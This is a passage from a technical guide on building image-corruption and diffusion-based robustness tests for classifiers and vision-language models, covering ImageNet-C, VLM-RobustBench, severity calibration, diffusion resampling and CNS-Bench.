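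The "brightness" change lightens pictures in ImageNet-C but darkens them in VLM-RobustBench. The strongest JPEG compression in VLM-RobustBench falls between the two mildest levels in ImageNet-C.

### Coding choices that create false findings

A square photograph rotated inside a fixed frame leaves four empty triangles, which most software fills with black. They cover $1-2/(1+\sin\theta+\cos\theta)$ of the frame, or 4% at 5 degrees, 10% at 15 and 15% at 30. A classifier may then fail because of the black areas rather than the tilt. Empty areas may also affect training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested several augmentation methods on images partly covered by a checkerboard, and only one did clearly better than ordinary training. They suspect that the empty space left by that method's geometric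 changes had prepared the network for covered regions.

Rotating a square image leaves empty triangles in the corners of the frame. The tester can remove them by cropping to a central square whose side is $1/(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)$ of the original, which is 0.82 at 15 degrees and 0.73 at 30. The tester must then compare the rotated image with an unrotated one cropped to the same square, or the score for rotation will include the effect of the crop.

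Rotation also causes a subtler problem. The source position of a rotated pixel usually falls between pixels, so the software has to estimate its value by interpolation. Taking the nearest pixel makes edges jagged, and averaging the neighbours blurs them slightly. To measure the effect, the tester can rotate an image by 15 degrees and then back again. The picture is upright but has been interpolated twice, so any errors the classifier didn't make on the original come from the resampling.

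Resizing an image can change the strength of edits made before it. A blur of $\sigma=4$ pixels on a photograph 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to less than one pixel when the photograph is resized to 224 pixels wide. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers a rebuilt version of ImageNet-C, and the release notes list corrections to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding. Scores from before and after such corrections aren't strictly comparable.

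Blur also has a hidden setting, the size of the kernel (the grid of weights). Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images with $\sigma=2$ and a kernel of 5 by 5 pixels, and called this roughly level 2 of ImageNet-C. This kernel reaches only one standard deviation from its centre and cuts off the rest of the bell curve. The remaining weights have a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is closer to level 1. Both models lost just three percentage points, and the weak blur may be part of the reason. Kornia, an image-processing library, has separate settings for kernel size, $\sigma$ and the treatment of borders, and a test report should give all three.

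Clipping makes the order of operations matter. If a program doubles the values 0.6 and 0.8 and clips them to 1, halving them afterwards gives 0.5 for both. If it halves them first and then doubles them, the original values return. Real camera sensors also clip when a scene is too bright, so clipping after a change of exposure is realistic, but clipping between later edits results only from how the software works.

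Compressed file formats also change the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that, because the images in ImageNet-C are lightly compressed JPEG files, a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues applied their changes in memory instead, and they warn that the difference can affect results, especially for changes to fine detail.

A copy of a program can behave differently from the original even if it looks faithful. YAMLE replaced the original motion blur with its own. Its starting kernel is labelled horizontal in the code but fills the middle column, so it blurs vertically before the random rotation. According to Ecosyste.ms' dependency listing, *hendrycks / robustness*, the original ImageNet-C code requires exact versions of its libraries, such as Pillow 5.0.0 and scikit-image 0.13.1. Testers who use newer versions should compare a few output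 images with the published ones.

A random seed determines which noise pattern or angle each image receives. Saxena and colleagues compute the seed from the image's number, so every model is tested on identical pictures and differences between models can't come from one getting easier changes by chance. This makes the results repeatable, but with only one draw per image, another seed could still give a somewhat different score.

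### Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that moving or rescaling an image by a few pixels can drastically change a convolutional network's prediction. The sensitivity to small shifts may be surprising, because the network applies the same filters at every position. Azulay and Weiss traced the problem to subsampling, in which a network discards some of its values to make the next layer smaller.

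Suppose a layer's responses along one row are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the next layer keeps every second value. The next layer receives 0, 0, 0, but if the picture moves by one pixel, it receives 1, 1, 1. The pattern is too fine for the coarser grid and turns into a false uniform signal, an error called aliasing. Many networks halve their resolution five times, so, ignoring border effects, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to leave the answer unchanged.

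Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied the standard remedy from signal processing, blurring before discarding values. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the row above becomes 0.5 everywhere, so shifting it no longer changes the result. Networks with this filter gave steadier predictions and were also more accurate on ImageNet. Chaman and Dokmanić (2021), in *Truly Shift-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, had the network keep whichever set of values has the largest responses, so that the selection moves with the image. This makes the output exactly stable when pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other, though in a real photograph new scenery enters instead. Vision transformers are also sensitive to shifts, because moving the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch.

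ImageNet-P, the second benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, measures this kind of instability. It turns each validation image into ten sequences of more than 30 frames, each using a different mild change. Eight sequences use motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale, and each frame slightly alters the one before it. The score for these is how often the prediction differs between neighbouring frames. For the two noise sequences, the score compares each frame's prediction with the one for the clean image. The predictions of ResNet-18, a standard network at the time, changed on 15.6% of the steps in the scale sequences.

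Crops, rotations and resizing all move the picture relative to the pixel grid, so a test of any of them should include a control that only shifts the picture by one to three pixels. If the shifts alone cause half of the errors in a rotation test, attributing all of the errors to rotation would be misleading.

### How strong to make the changes

The most common choice is to use fixed severity levels from an existing benchmark. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich used three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Five levels of each give 75 altered copies of every validation image. They added some random variation within each level, so each image has its own fog cloud. Fixed levels let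 researchers compare new results with old ones, but different changes at the same level are not necessarily equally strong.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each degradation by its source (environment, sensor and optics, image processing, or data transfer) and by its visible effect, such as blur or noise. Using both labels helps because a moving camera and a smoothing filter can both cause blur, yet a system that copes with one may fail on the other. The paper also measures how unequally the degradations change images, using three measures to compare altered images with the originals. PSNR reflects the average squared difference between pixels, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images. Higher LPIPS values mean a larger difference.

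| Change, LPIPS at each level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| JPEG compression | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Saturation | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Elastic warping | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

By this measure, the mildest Gaussian noise changes an image more than level 3 of JPEG compression. The rows for saturation and elastic warping don't rise steadily because of their settings in YAMLE. Levels 1 and 2 of saturation drain colour from the picture, while levels 3 to 5 intensify it, starting with a mild doubling. The first two levels of elastic warping also stretch the whole image by moving its reference points up to 10% or 20% of its width, compared with 2% at the higher levels. A curve of accuracy against level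 would therefore be meaningless for either change.

Severity levels also differ between sources. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C with one from image-quality research and found that their levels 1 to 5 do not match. They also ran an object detector on 5,000 photographs under 59 degradations. At the same nominal level, degradations in the ImageNet-C style generally lowered the detector's performance more than those from image-quality research.

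A tester who wants to compare kinds of change can match levels by visibility instead. In the table, an LPIPS of 0.3 corresponds roughly to Gaussian noise slightly below level 1, blur just below level 2 and JPEG compression just above level 3. But the match depends on the measure. By PSNR, fog at level 3 is a larger change than Gaussian noise at level 3 (12.3 against 15.8 decibels, where lower means more damage), but by LPIPS it is much smaller (0.311 against 0.513). LPIPS also relies on a neural network, so equal values may partly reflect equal difficulty for networks rather than equal visibility to people. A sample of human judgements is the safer standard. Measures that compare images point by point are unsuitable for rotations and shifts, for which the angle or distance is a better scale.

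If the aim is to estimate errors in use, the levels of each change should be based on the cameras being used. Phones record tilt and exposure time, and a few hundred stored photographs show how much brightness varies. Motion blur can be calculated from these exposure times and the speed at which the camera turns. If a camera turns at 5 degrees per second during a 1/30-second exposure, it sweeps a sixth of a degree, which is about half a pixel for a 65-degree field of view and a final image 224 pixels wide. A quarter-second exposure in dim light gives about four pixels. The motion blur kernels in the ImageNet-C code start at 21 pixels, so by comparison they represent a badly shaken camera.

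### Single changes and combinations

Testing one change at a time shows which changes a classifier is sensitive to. Real photographs often combine changes, since a picture taken at dusk may be dark, noisy and blurred at once, and the combined effect can differ from the sum of the separate effects. If darkness alone lowers accuracy by two points and blur alone by three, but the two together lower it by twelve, the interaction accounts for seven points that tests of single changes would miss.

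Trying every combination is rarely practical, since eight changes at three levels give 504 ordered pairs of different changes. It is usually enough to test each change alone and then test random pairs of mild changes, because two strong changes together often make the picture unrecognizable.

The changes should be applied in the order they occur in a camera, with lens and motion blur first, then sensor noise, then colour processing and compression. Adding noise before blur makes the test much easier, because a blur with $\sigma=2$ reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by about 86%.

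### When the test resembles the training

A test can be unfair even if its exact operation was left out of training, as Mintun and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and then tested them on it. Geometric augmentations helped, but colour augmentations didn't. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies that have been shifted look like motion blur.

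To measure such similarity, they described each transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained in the ordinary way. Their distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large sample of augmentations and the average runs over random versions $c$ of the corruption. The minimum reflects the fact that a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

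They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic augmentations. The distance predicted the error well for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6, but brightness was one of the exceptions.

Mintun and colleagues measured how much robustness remains when the test no longer resembles the training. They wrote 30 new corruptions, selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, and set their severity levels so that the new set was about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network.

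| Training of the ResNet-50 network | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix (overlaid altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian lowered the error by almost nine points on ImageNet-C, but by only about one on the dissimilar set. AugMix kept more than half of its advantage. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other causes, such as more training data, showed no consistent decline, so the dissimilar set was not simply harder. The rankings still depend on this one selection of corruptions. When two of the ten were removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian did no better than ordinary training.

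More recent results confirm that rankings can change between test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors relative to those of an older network, so lower is better. TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit to each training image, beat AugMix on ImageNet-C (70.3 against 72.8) but lost to it narrowly on the dissimilar set (75.5 against 74.8). Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, beat both on the dissimilar set, at 71.4.

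Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data and keeping some for a final test. Whole families should be held out, because speckle noise is hardly new to a network tuned on Gaussian noise. Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) too similar to the main 15 to serve as an independent check. The training of commercial models is often secret, so a tester can't rule out overlap with the test corruptions. The best available substitute for a held-out set is newly written changes from several families.

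### Results for vision-language models

VLM-RobustBench applies these methods to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They used 42 changes at three levels each and seven changes without levels, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. The questions were multiple choice, which made the task a form of classification. Of these, 869 came from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and 532 came from MMMU-Pro, which demands more reasoning.

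They also asked the questions without any picture, a control worth using in other tests. For the nine models in the main comparison, removing the picture lowered scores by an average of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Damaging the picture is unlikely to change scores much on questions that models often answer without it, so the MMBench figures are more informative.

| Accuracy lost on MMBench, in points | Qwen3-VL: low, mid, high | InternVL3.5: low, mid, high |
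|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2, 0.4, 6.1 | 0.6, 1.6, 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

On average across the nine models, turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, mirroring it by 6.9 and removing colour by 3.2. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Within the Qwen family, the models with 4 and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their original accuracy in 3.8% of settings.

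Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", but the evidence is mixed. On MMBench, neither ordinary rotation of up to 30 degrees, nor Gaussian blur, nor a hue shift was among the five most harmful changes for any model. The largest losses come from upsampling, which enlarges the picture up to six times. They don't say how the picture returns to its original size. If the program cropped it, only 1/36 of the scene remained at the highest level, and the losses would reflect missing content rather than sensitivity to interpolation. Mirroring is also a doubtful test, because it changes the correct answer to any question about left and right. The models appear to tolerate JPEG compression, but the settings tested were mild by the standard of ImageNet-C.

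Their other main claim is that severity predicts difficulty poorly. This is clearly true across different kinds of change, since weak glass blur did more harm than strong JPEG compression. Glass blur even became less harmful at higher levels, possibly because it shuffles neighbouring pixels and then smooths them, so stronger smoothing hides the shuffling. Within a single kind of change, though, harm usually rose with severity on MMBench, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. Harm failed to rise steadily in 30% of cases, but some of those reversals are probably due to chance, since the figure counts even the smallest ones and a single question is worth 0.12 points.

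### An example pipeline

The following test suits a classifier of ordinary photographs that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

1. Load each photograph at full size, turn it upright according to its orientation tag and convert the pixel values to decimals between 0 and 1. Shrink it with an anti-aliasing filter until the shorter side has 275 pixels, and keep the central square.
2. Save the central 224 pixels, unaltered, as the control. A 275-pixel square leaves just enough margin to rotate by 15 degrees without black corners.
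3. Compute a random seed from the image number, the name of the change and the number of the draw. Leave out the level, so that the mild and strong versions tilt or smear in the same direction.
4. For a rotation, turn the 275-pixel square and then take its central 224 pixels. For a crop, choose a random window inside the control image and enlarge it. If both apply, combine them into one interpolation.
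5. Apply any other changes in the order blur, brightness, contrast, saturation, hue. Clip after brightness and again at the end.
6. Round to 256 steps and store the result without loss, except in the JPEG condition. Skip the classifier's usual resizing and cropping, but keep its scaling of pixel values.
7. Run the extra controls: shifts of one to three pixels, and a rotation by 15 degrees and back.
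8. Look at 50 images from every condition before running the classifier. This catches most coding errors.
9. Keep one unrelated family of changes, such as elastic warping, for a final test, and don't use it to choose or tune the classifier.

The values below are fixed, and only signs, directions and positions are random. An estimate of the classifier's errors in use would instead need values drawn from measurements of the actual cameras.

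| Change | Mild | Strong | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, share of side kept | 0.9 | 0.7 | Keeps 81% or 49% of the area |
| Rotation | ±5° | ±15° | VLM-RobustBench, low and mid |
| Brightness factor | 0.7 or 1.3 | 0.3 or 1.7 | VLM-RobustBench, low and mid |
| Contrast factor | 0.7 or 1.3 | 0.3 or 1.8 | VLM-RobustBench, low and mid |
| Saturation factor | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.1 or 2.5 | VLM-RobustBench, low and mid |
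| Hue shift | ±5° | ±10° | At most the low level of VLM-RobustBench, since larger shifts soon look unnatural |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma$ | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | ImageNet-C, levels 1 and 2, with a kernel at least $6\sigma$ wide |
| Motion blur, length | 5 pixels | 9 pixels | VLM-RobustBench, low and mid |
| JPEG quality | 80 | 50 | VLM-RobustBench, low and mid |
| Random pair of the above | both mild | not used | Two strong changes may hide the object |

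## Making test images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can turn a dog's head, change its coat or cover the ground behind it with snow, because it has learned from a large collection of pictures how dogs and snow usually look. Crops, blurs and colour shifts can't make these changes because they alter a finished photograph. However, the tester has less control over the result than with these simpler edits. The model may turn the dog into another animal, and it leaves faint traces in every image that can also cause classification errors.

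### How a diffusion model works

Training starts from ordinary pictures. A program adds Gaussian noise to a picture in many small steps, often 1,000, until nothing recognizable remains. At step $t$ it multiplies the previous image by $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds noise with variance $\beta_t$. The list of all the $\beta$ values is the noise schedule. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so the program can also jump straight to any step:

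$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,e,\qquad a_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture and $e$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over the schedule.

A neural network predicts the noise from the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction $\hat e$ and the true noise $e$. Substituting $\hat e$ for $e$ in the equation above and solving for $x_0$ gives an estimate of the clean image.

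When the noise is strong, that estimate is blurred. Many different pictures could lie under the same noise, and as Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2024), in *DiffAug*, explain, the estimate is an average over all of them. To get a sharp picture, the model removes only a little noise at a time:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\hat e\right)+\eta_t$$

The term $\eta_t$ is a small amount of fresh noise, added at every step except the last. Early steps in this reverse process set the layout, and later steps fill in detail that fits it. When the process starts from pure noise, it produces an entirely new picture.

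### Resampling a photograph

Luzi, Mayer and colleagues (2022), in *Boomerang*, start the reverse process partway, from a noisy copy of a real photograph. This is diffusion resampling, and the algorithm is short:

1. Choose a step $t$ and calculate $a_t$ from the schedule.
2. Draw a noise image $e$ and compute $x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$.
3. Run the reverse process from step $t$ down to step 1.
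4. Save the result with its label, the value of $t$ and the random seed.

Adding the noise takes a single calculation, so nearly all the computing time goes into the reverse process. Running it from step $t$ takes about $t/T$ of the time needed to generate a picture from scratch, where $T$ is the total number of steps. Repeating the process with new noise produces another variant of the same photograph.

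In a common schedule, $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Since each $\beta$ is small, $a_t$ is close to $\exp(-\sum\beta_i)$. The $\beta$ values add up to 0.645 by step 250, which gives $a_t=0.52$, and to 2.535 by step 500, which gives $a_t=0.08$. At step 250, the photograph and the noise therefore have nearly equal weights (0.72 and 0.69). At step 500, the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, so the noise is about 3.6 times as strong relative to the photograph as it was at step 250.

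The model can still recover much of the scene because noise cancels over large areas. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise at step 500 has a standard deviation of 3.4 relative to the photograph, which hides any single pixel. Averaging over a block of 16 by 16 pixels reduces this to 0.21, so a pale dog on a dark lawn still shows up as a pale patch, but the model has to generate details such as the fur.

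Luzi and colleagues ran three models from 25%, 30% and 40% of their schedules, choosing these values by eye so that the results differed visibly from the originals. How much noise can be added before a label becomes wrong depends on the categories. When they resampled photographs of faces with the caption "picture of a person", the results still showed people, but as the noise grew, two face-recognition networks increasingly treated them as different people from those in the originals. Labels naming the individuals would therefore have become wrong.

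They also trained classifiers on resampled images with the original labels. On ImageNet, this gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for training on the real photographs and 39.8% for training on images that another generator had made from scratch. Most of the labels must still have matched the images. But a classifier can learn despite a fair number of wrong labels, so a tester can't infer from this result what share of the images is valid.

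### Why step numbers don't carry over

"Resampled from halfway" means very different amounts of noise in different models. The table gives $a$ for three widely used schedules: the linear one above, the one in Stable Diffusion (a text-to-image model), and a cosine schedule, in which $a$ is roughly $\cos^2(\pi t/2T)$.

| Share of the schedule | Linear | Stable Diffusion | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
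| 25% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A step number indicates how much noise was added only if the schedule is known. The halfway point of the cosine schedule has about as much noise as step 262 of the linear one. Many programs also skip steps to save time. One of the models that Luzi and colleagues used condenses 1,000 steps into 100, so its step 40 has a very different amount of noise from step 40 of the full schedule. The same problem applies to steps 50 and 25, from which *ImageNet-E* starts its edits.

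Even the same $a$ can have different effects in Stable Diffusion than in a model that adds noise to pixels. Stable Diffusion is a latent model, which means it first compresses the picture with an autoencoder and then adds noise to the compressed version, where one number affects a whole patch of pixels. When Luzi and colleagues used resampling to sharpen low-resolution pictures, Stable Diffusion added detail only at noise levels so high that the result no longer closely resembled the original. They suspect this happens because the noise is added in the compressed space. A test report should therefore state the model, the schedule, the value of $a$ and whether the noise was added to pixels or a compressed version, and include a direct measure of how much the images changed, such as LPIPS.

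### When the class changes

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured how a classifier's responses change as the starting step increases. They resampled 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, with a 1,000-step model. They ran each original and its variant through ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, and compared the responses in every layer. Early layers respond to local features such as edges and textures, while the last layer gives the class scores.

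With little noise, the early layers changed first and the class scores stayed similar. Near the midpoint of the noise schedule, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply. Beyond that point, the early layers matched best. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. With more noise, it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. Three ResNet classifiers showed the same pattern.

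The averaging argument above explains why fine detail changes first, but not why the class changes so abruptly or why some details outlast it. Sclocchi and colleagues explain both with a simplified model in which a class determines large parts, such as a head, and each part determines smaller ones, such as eyes and ears. Suppose every feature consists of $s$ smaller ones, and only a share $f$ of all combinations is possible. Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy image assigns to the true value of a small feature. If there are many possible features, the probability for the true larger feature is approximately

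$$p'=\frac{p^s}{p^s+f(1-p^s)}$$

The factor $f$ appears because impossible combinations are excluded. With $s=2$ and $f=1/4$, the threshold is $p=1/3$. A starting probability of 0.40 rises to 0.43, 0.48 and 0.54 over the next three levels and keeps rising towards 1, while a starting probability of 0.30 falls to 0.28, 0.26 and 0.22 and keeps falling. After enough levels, a slight difference in noise determines whether the image keeps its class, even though the small features change gradually.

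The location of the threshold is less certain than its existence. In a later study, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) divided each image into 49 patches and described them with CLIP. The groups of patches that changed together were largest when the noise level was 60% to 70% of the way through the schedule. On the linear schedule, $a$ is 0.08 at step 500 but only 0.03 at step 600 and 0.007 at step 700, so the two estimates differ greatly in how much of the photograph remains.

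Neither experiment can certify labels for a test of classifiers, because both use a neural network to detect the change. Suppose ConvNeXt labels a resampled dog "sofa". The picture may now show a sofa, or it may still show a dog with an odd texture that causes the error. The purpose of the test is to tell these cases apart, and a second classifier may make the same mistake. The ConvNeXt curve also tracks the most common similarity among the images, so it can stay high after a minority have changed class. The switch from one dog breed to another may well come earlier than the switch from leopard to wolf. A tester should start well below half the schedule and have people check the labels.

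### What a class label or caption changes

The model in both experiments was unconditional, so it received no description of the picture. In the later study, the researchers chose an unconditional model to ensure that the class would change at an intermediate step. A conditional model receives a class name or caption at every step and steers towards it, even from pure noise. Given the word "whippet", it should usually turn a very noisy photograph of a whippet into another whippet, although the pose and background may be new. The abrupt change of class can therefore weaken or disappear.

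Most text-to-image models strengthen this effect with classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the caption ($\hat e_c$) and without it ($\hat e_\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat e=\hat e_\varnothing+w\,(\hat e_c-\hat e_\varnothing)$$

At $w=1$, this is the ordinary prediction with the caption. Dünkel and colleagues used $w=7.5$ for CNS-Bench. Strong guidance makes the class more obvious, which helps keep the label correct but may also make the test too easy. For example, a whippet meant to be half hidden behind a fence may appear in full view. The caption also has to be as specific as the label, since "a photo of a dog" permits any breed.

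Guidance causes another problem when the tester wants to change one thing in a real photograph and keep everything else the same. Editing programs often use inversion, which runs a version of the process without random noise to find a starting point that reproduces the photograph. *CFG++* (2024) shows that with standard guidance, inversion fails to reconstruct the original, and the edits come out saturated and less faithful. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by adjusting the input for the prediction without a caption until the reconstruction matches the photograph. It then edits the caption but leaves the class word unchanged.

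### Separating content from artefacts

A classifier may fail on a diffusion image because of what the image shows or because of artefacts, the traces that the generator leaves. Let $E_{\text{real}}$ be the error rate on real photographs, $E_{\text{gen}}$ the rate on images from the generator without any edit, and $E_{\text{edit}}$ the rate on edited ones. Then

$$E_{\text{edit}}-E_{\text{real}}=(E_{\text{edit}}-E_{\text{gen}})+(E_{\text{gen}}-E_{\text{real}})$$

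The difference $E_{\text{gen}}-E_{\text{real}}$ measures the effect of using a generator at all. Only $E_{\text{edit}}-E_{\text{gen}}$ can measure sensitivity to the edit, and only if the artefacts are equally strong with and without it. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how models read financial charts, states that comparing matched pairs of charts isolates the effect of their meaning only if the artefacts are the same in both or a control subtracts them. A classifier could distinguish its generated charts from others with an AUC of 0.93 (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one).

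With a latent model, the tester should first compress and decompress each photograph without adding noise. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 colour image to 16,384, which saves a lot of computation but loses information. *VIVAT* (2025) studies the visible artefacts in images reconstructed by such autoencoders.

The loss can affect a classifier even when people see nothing wrong with the images. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) passed chest X-rays through this autoencoder. A visual check of 100 reconstructions gave an average quality score of 4.5 out of 5 and found no problematic change to the diagnostic information. A classifier's AUC changed little for fluid around the lungs (0.877 to 0.881) but fell for lung lesions (0.766 to 0.728). A tester who didn't measure the effect of reconstruction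 alone could easily mistake that drop for sensitivity to an edit.

A model that works directly on pixels has no autoencoder, so the nearest equivalents are resizing alone and a pass with very little noise. The low-noise pass also changes the image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that when CIFAR-10 images with faint added noise were run through a diffusion model, the results were further from the clean originals than the noisy images had been. The model brought images closer to the originals only when the added noise was very strong.

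**An unedited generated baseline.** For directed edits, the tester also needs unedited images from the same generator, made with the same seeds and settings. Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with the caption "A picture of a", followed by the class name. A ResNet-50 classified only 68% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 74% when they used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from its ImageNet photographs. Neither set of images had been edited, so the six-point difference came entirely from how the generator depicted the classes.

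Pasting an object into an image can leave stronger traces of editing than using a diffusion model. *ImageNet-E* resizes an object by cutting it out, filling the hole and putting the object back at its new size. It compares the edited images with real ones using FID, a distance between two sets of images in a neural network's feature space. Plain pasting gave an FID of 50.64, and blending the object in with a diffusion model lowered it to 32.59. Some of the errors on the pasted images could therefore come from visible seams rather than the object's size.

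If classifiers fail on snow from one generator but not from another, the failures may have more to do with the generator than with snow. For a fair comparison, everything except the generator should stay the same. *GenSyn10* (2026), a set of 60,000 images for testing detectors of synthetic pictures, uses the same caption system and the same method of shrinking images for three generators, and holds back a fourth for a separate check. Agreement between two generators is still weak evidence if they share an autoencoder or most of their training data.

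### Classifiers trained on diffusion images

Overlap between training and test data can also distort diffusion tests. In DiffAug, Sastry and colleagues add a random amount of noise to each training image, remove it in a single step, and train the classifier to assign the original label to the blurred result. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C from 17.9% to 20.9%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.2% and 76.0%). Combining the predictions for several denoised copies of each test image raised accuracy on the same corruptions to 32.2%.

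A classifier with this training has already been exposed to something very similar to diffusion resampling. If it does well on a resampling test, it may have become insensitive to the generator's traces without getting any better at recognizing unfamiliar dogs. The tester should check whether the training included diffusion images and, if it did, make the test images with a different generator. Even then, the score isn't comparable with that of a classifier trained only on photographs.

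With strong noise, DiffAug made some of the dogs in the training images look like buildings. Sastry and colleagues accept this because a single denoising step also makes such images blurry, and the classifier can learn to be less confident about blurry images. They avoid the full reverse process because it would produce sharp pictures with the wrong label. A resampling test can produce such pictures, so an image can look clean and convincing even when its label is no longer correct.

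### Directed edits with CNS-Bench

Resampling changes whatever the noise has destroyed, so the tester can't use it to add something specific, such as snow. Adding "in heavy snow" to the caption produces snow, but it often rearranges the whole picture and gives the tester no way to increase the snow slightly. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench, presented at ICCV 2025, to vary one condition gradually while keeping the layout.

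For each class and each condition, they trained a slider, a small set of adjustments $\theta_{\text{slider}}$ to the weights $\theta$ of Stable Diffusion 2.0:

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{slider}}$$

The slider is trained to capture the difference between, say, "whippet" and "whippet in heavy snow". At $s=0$, the model generates the ordinary picture, and a larger $s$ should add more snow. The slider is off for the first quarter of the reverse process, when the model sets the layout, and on for the rest.

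The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Six shifts are weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), and eight are styles, including cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy. Each shift has five levels, from $s=0.5$ to $s=2.5$, plus the unedited picture. With 50 random seeds for each class and shift, the benchmark has 420,000 images.

The slider levels are less exact than rotation angles. Raising the slider by 0.5 increased the match between image and shift, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at $s=1$, 49% at $s=1.5$ and 84% at $s=2.5$. High accuracy at $s=1$ is weak evidence of robustness, since most of those images don't clearly show the shift.

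#### Removing images that have lost their class

Setting a slider too high can destroy the object in the image. To build and test an automatic filter, Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 snow and cartoon images, set aside the easy cases, and had two people judge each of the roughly 2,700 difficult ones. Their filter makes four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the image with a caption, which names either the class alone or the class and the shift. The other two compare the image with its unedited version, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The filter removes an image that fails at least two checks.

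| Filter | Bad images removed | Good images wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CNS-Bench, four checks | 88% | 12% |
| CLIP caption match | 90% | 36% |

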